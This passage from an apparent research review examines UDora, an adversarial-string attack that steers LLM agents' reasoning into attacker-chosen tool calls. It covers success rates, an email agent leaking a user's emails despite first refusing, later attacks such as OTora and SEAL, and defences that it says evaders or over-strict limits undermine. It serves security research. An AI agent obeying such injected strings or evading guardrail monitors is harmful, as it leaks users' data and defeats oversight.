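Both papers also propose new attacks that outperform UDora, so the researchers had less reason to get the best results from it. Some of their choices lowered UDora's reported scores. *Pair-Aware Optimization* uses the one-response figures for AgentHarm, although the group had measured rates 11 to 16 points higher with three responses. On InjecAgent with Ministral, the main comparison in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* gives UDora 28% at best, although joint insertion with three responses had reached 34%. But on InjecAgent with Llama, they chose the one-response figures, which were better for UDora. The effects of these choices are far too small to explain a fall from 91% to 44%. A mistake in running UDora could explain it, but GCG's scores also fell, so a fault specific to UDora is less likely to be the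 main cause. Zhang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome when they compared UDora with GCG.

Li and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, but they still measured high success rates for UDora. In their white-box tests on shopping, email and operating-system agents, UDora produced a valid call to the target tool in 87% to 94% of cases, compared with 77% to 85% for GCG. The target text appeared in 90% to 96% of responses, so when an agent wrote the tool's name, it nearly always made a working call too. Agents may resist these calls less than requests to move money or help with a crime, because opening a web page is a more ordinary action.

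Li and colleagues' results also contain an unexplained gap. OTora succeeded in 93% to 95% of cases with the shopping agent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but in only 74% with the same agent and model in a separate test of where to insert the target text. In that test, random positions succeeded in 55% of cases and a fixed opening in 49%. These results support UDora's idea of choosing positions by score, but the difference of about 20 points between two tests of one method makes the 87% to 94% for UDora harder to rely on.

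## Deployed agents, later attacks and defences

Zhang and colleagues measured UDora's success rates on small open models that they ran themselves. They also attacked two agents built on hosted models and suggested four defences without testing them. Other researchers have since published stronger attacks and many defences, but apparently nobody has published a test of a defence against UDora itself, so the evidence on defences comes from related attacks.

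### The email agent and Sonar

The first agent was an email assistant from the documentation of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could read and answer messages in a Gmail account, and had instructions not to leak private information. When the attacker's email asked for the user's last five emails, the agent refused, citing privacy and security. When the attacker added an adversarial string to the request, the agent fetched the emails and sent their contents to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers could also extract personal profile information this way.

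The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's weights and used only the output probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. The target text was the name of the tool that fetches emails. Fetching emails leaks nothing by itself, but the attacker's email also contained a plain request for their contents, and the agent then sent them.

The other agent was Sonar, Perplexity's web search agent. The researchers reused strings from the AgentHarm tests on Llama 3.1 and found that they adapted easily to Sonar. An attacker could use such a string to make the agent research a topic like money laundering and return references. This is closer to getting a harmful answer from a chatbot than to making an agent move money or leak emails.

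Both case studies give only examples, which show that the attacks can work but not how often, or how many strings failed first. The email case also compares the attack with only one refusal of the plain request. GPT-4o can respond differently to the same email, so the plain request might sometimes have worked too.

Some deployed agents had simpler weaknesses at the time. Zhang and colleagues note that an OpenAI setting that forces the model to call a tool could make it follow most of AgentHarm's malicious requests. Supplying the first few words of the response of Anthropic's computer-use agent had a similar effect. Both methods require control over how the model is called, which an attacker who can only send the agent an email does not have.

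### Attacks that build on UDora

OTora, the time-wasting attack by Li and colleagues, uses a UDora-style string only to make the agent open a web page. The page contains a long reasoning problem, which the agent works on before it finishes the user's task. For a shopping agent running on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this raised the average running time from 30 to 325 seconds and produced 9.7 times as much reasoning text. The agent still got 96.1% of tasks right, compared with 95% without the attack, so the user would see no sign of the attack in its answers.

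OTora's strings led to a valid call in 89% to 95% of cases when the attacker had access to the model's weights, and in 39% to 58% without that access. The comparison is rough because the tests without weights used different, older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single string that works at any step of a task. UDora fits its string to one step, but an agent may take ten, and an attacker seldom knows at which one the agent will read the string. In SEAL, the attacker also supplies a tool with a plausible description, such as one for repairing garbled text. The string leads the agent to mention in its reasoning the problem the tool is supposed to solve, and the agent then tends to call the tool.

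Zhou and colleagues tested this at 52 points across seven tasks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, two versions of SEAL succeeded at 39 and 41 of these points, and an adapted version of UDora at 7. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two versions of SEAL succeeded at 47 and 40 points, the adapted UDora at 23, and a misleading tool description without any optimised string at 38. The adaptation replaced UDora's usual target text, the name of the tool, with words such as "DecodingError", so these results are weak evidence about the original method.

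UDora did much better when the researchers ran a new search at every step, succeeding at 5 of 6 points in one task and 8 of 9 in another. The better version of SEAL managed 6 and 8 with one fixed string per task. The researchers call the access UDora needs for this unrealistic, since the attacker would have to watch the agent at work and make a new string before each step. The result suggests, though, that steering an agent through its reasoning still works late in a long task if the string fits the current step.

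### Gradient search and newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a study of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, raises the more basic question of whether gradient search is worth the effort. In it, David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr combined 20 user tasks with attacker goals to make 80 test cases. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. This test is stricter than UDora's, which counted choosing the tool or clicking on the product that the attacker wanted.

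On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts and TAP in 45.2%. TAP uses one language model to write injections in ordinary language and another to score them, and develops the best ones further. A TAP search took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG. In two of the four workplaces, Hofer and colleagues also tested a version of GCG that chose tokens at random instead of using gradients. The success rate was about 33% with random choice and 25% with gradients.

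They did not test UDora. Their version of GCG aimed for a fixed sentence in which the agent announces the attacker's action. Zhang and colleagues designed UDora to avoid such targets, so it might have closed some of the gap. But UDora uses gradients to propose new strings in much the same way as GCG, and the result with random tokens suggests that the gradients may add little. The attack on the email agent also worked without gradients.

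Hofer and colleagues also took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models, using 20 of the test cases. They made some strings for a single case and others to work across many.

| Model attacked | Strings made for one case | Strings made for many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
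| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings also worked fairly well on much larger models in the same family, but hardly at all on most models from other companies. Whether the Sonar result is surprising depends on which model Sonar ran on, which Zhang and colleagues don't identify.

Attacking GPT-5 directly worked somewhat better. TAP succeeded in at most 4.7% of attempts, but across four separate searches, at least one attack worked in 30% of the test cases. GPT-5 mostly ignored injected instructions to drop the user's task, and often asked a question instead of acting. The successful injections made the harmful action look like part of the task, for instance by putting the attacker's payment details in a bill. The success rate also depended on which model wrote the injections, falling from 4.7% to 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote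 them. A model that resists today's attacks may therefore do worse once attackers have better models.

SEAL's results are less reassuring. Zhou and colleagues report that strings made on the small Qwen and Llama models still worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both newer than the models in the AgentDojo study. Their attacker also controls a tool's description, which gives the agent a plausible reason to call the tool. That may explain why SEAL transfers much better than GCG.

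### Hiding the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues suggest, as one defence, showing users only a summary of the agent's reasoning, as OpenAI did with its o1 model. Without the full reasoning, an attacker can't directly find where the target text would fit.

Hiding the agent's reasoning would probably have made the email attack harder, but the attacker could still have tried other methods. Someone who has the model's weights can run it privately and read all its reasoning. Transferring a string doesn't require seeing the target's reasoning, as the Sonar case shows. SEAL's attacker prepares the whole attack on another model, and TAP needs only the agent's answers and tool calls. How well these methods work depends heavily on the model, as the gap between TAP's results on Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 shows.

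### Guardrail systems

A guardrail system monitors the agent and blocks unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite GuardAgent, in which a second agent monitors the first, and AGrail, which adapts its safety checks over time. Even if the adversarial string changes the agent's reasoning, the guardrail can stop the tool call that follows.

A guardrail can detect a malicious call most easily when the call is plainly out of place, such as a cryptocurrency deposit during a question about a calendar. Detection is harder in a shop, where the agent is supposed to click on products and the guardrail has to detect that it is clicking on the wrong one. If the guardrail reads the same page as the agent, the attacker can also try to write a string that gets past the guardrail and still manipulates the agent.

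*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a guardrail that avoids this last problem for poisoned tool descriptions. The guardrail checks whether a tool call fits the user's task and whether the call looks suspicious, and neither check reads the poisoned descriptions. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded when the attacker reworded the description to get past the checks, and the success rate was very low when the attacker used TAP or a similar search. Protecting an agent from UDora is harder because the string sits in a web page or email that the agent must read for its task. A guardrail that didn't read the page couldn't check whether the agent had picked the right product.

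### Adversarial training

Developers could also train the model on examples of attacks until it learns to ignore them. This would make a working string harder to find, but an attacker with the new weights could run the search again. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the training may make the model less capable in general.

The closest evidence comes from a test of SecAlign, which trains a model to follow the user's request instead of instructions in outside content. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered the success rates of SEAL's two versions by only 1.9 and 11.5 percentage points. They suggest that SEAL gets past SecAlign because it presents the attacker's tool as a way to help with the user's task. SecAlign might do better against UDora on InjecAgent, where the string accompanies an explicit planted instruction, but WebShop has no such instruction for the model to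 ignore. Training on UDora's own strings might work better in both settings, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### A second model that checks the reasoning

A separate model could compare the agent's reasoning with the user's request and the page before allowing any action. This is the most direct defence against UDora, which works by manipulating that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that telling manipulated reasoning from ordinary reasoning is still an open problem.

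Zhou and colleagues built a checker of this kind from GPT-5, specifically to catch SEAL. It received the task, the tool output, the agent's reasoning and its planned tool call, but still missed 36 of 39 successful attacks by one version of SEAL and 27 of 41 by the other. The agent's reasoning looked sound because the attacker's tool was presented as solving exactly the problem the agent had mentioned. The checker also raised false alarms, and in one task it blocked half of the normal runs.

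UDora might be easier to catch. In the laundry bag case, a checker could have spotted the false price by comparing it with the page, and in the calendar case, the agent's reason for using the deposit tool made little sense. But these mistakes were side effects of the search, and an attacker who knew about the checker could search for reasoning that it would accept. The defence also fails when an agent acts without writing any reasoning, as Ministral often did on AgentHarm.

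### Filters for unreadable text

UDora's strings tend to be jumbles of words and symbols, so an obvious defence is to remove such text before the agent reads it. A common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that 5% of normal instructions would exceed. The filter missed 78.85% of SEAL attacks on average, but unlike UDora's, SEAL's search penalises improbable text. The filter would probably catch more of UDora's strings, at least until attackers added the same penalty. It may also raise false alarms on product titles, since many are strings of keywords and codes.

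Other filters look for planted instructions instead of strange text. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested two trained classifiers, ProtectAI and PIGuard, on tasks where some outside instructions were helpful, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. The filters had trouble telling these instructions from attacks, and the agents using the filters could complete almost none of their tasks.

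Tests of defences also tend to use easier attacks than UDora. Wang and colleagues found that researchers still test defences mainly on hand-written injections, even though attacks now commonly use automated search. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injections. The paper leaves out white-box attacks such as GCG because most agents run on models whose weights are secret. That is a fair reason for hosted models, but not for agents built on open-weight models.

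When researchers use stronger attacks, many defences fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites tests in which four variants of GCG achieved consistently high success rates against eight defences. Hofer and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. Gradient search was the least effective method Nasr and colleagues used, so resisting a GCG-style attack is not enough to show that a defence is strong.

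### Limits on what tools may do

*NOMOS* (2026) argues that defences that depend on what an attack looks like are fragile, and proposes turning written policies into fixed checks on tool calls. Such checks restrict what the agent can do after it has reasoned, without recognising the attack string or repairing the reasoning.

How well this would work against UDora depends on the task. A system called Tool Filter removes tools that the user's request doesn't need, so it would probably have removed the deposit tool in the calendar case. It wouldn't have helped with the laundry bags because the agent needed to click on products. A rule that enforced the user's $50 limit would have helped there, but not when the user wanted Nike shoes and the attacker's product was a reasonably priced pair of Adidas. The email agent had to read and reply to messages, so it would have needed a rule about what information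 it could send, such as never sending the contents of one person's email to someone else.

*SecureGARD* (2026), a defence that checks each tool call against the current state of the task, reports that no attacks succeeded on three benchmarks. Without a defence, 27.3% to 50.0% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. DRIFT, an earlier system that plans the permitted actions in advance and checks later changes to the plan, let through 2.3% to 4.7% of attacks.

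The limits can also stop the agent from doing its job. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls where data can go. It prevented nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while leaving the agent useful, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Li, Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL, Tool Filter and DRIFT made agents much less useful on AgentDyn, where all 60 tasks require such changes. Progent, which adjusts an agent's access to tools as it works, also performed poorly when there were many tools to choose from.

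Limits on time and reasoning length would be the natural protection against OTora, but they have a similar drawback. Li and colleagues point out that a tight limit cuts off difficult but legitimate tasks, while a loose one leaves room for a slower attack. Security checks also take time and computing power. When Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, those that controlled the agent's actions often made it cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that it couldn't complete complex tasks.
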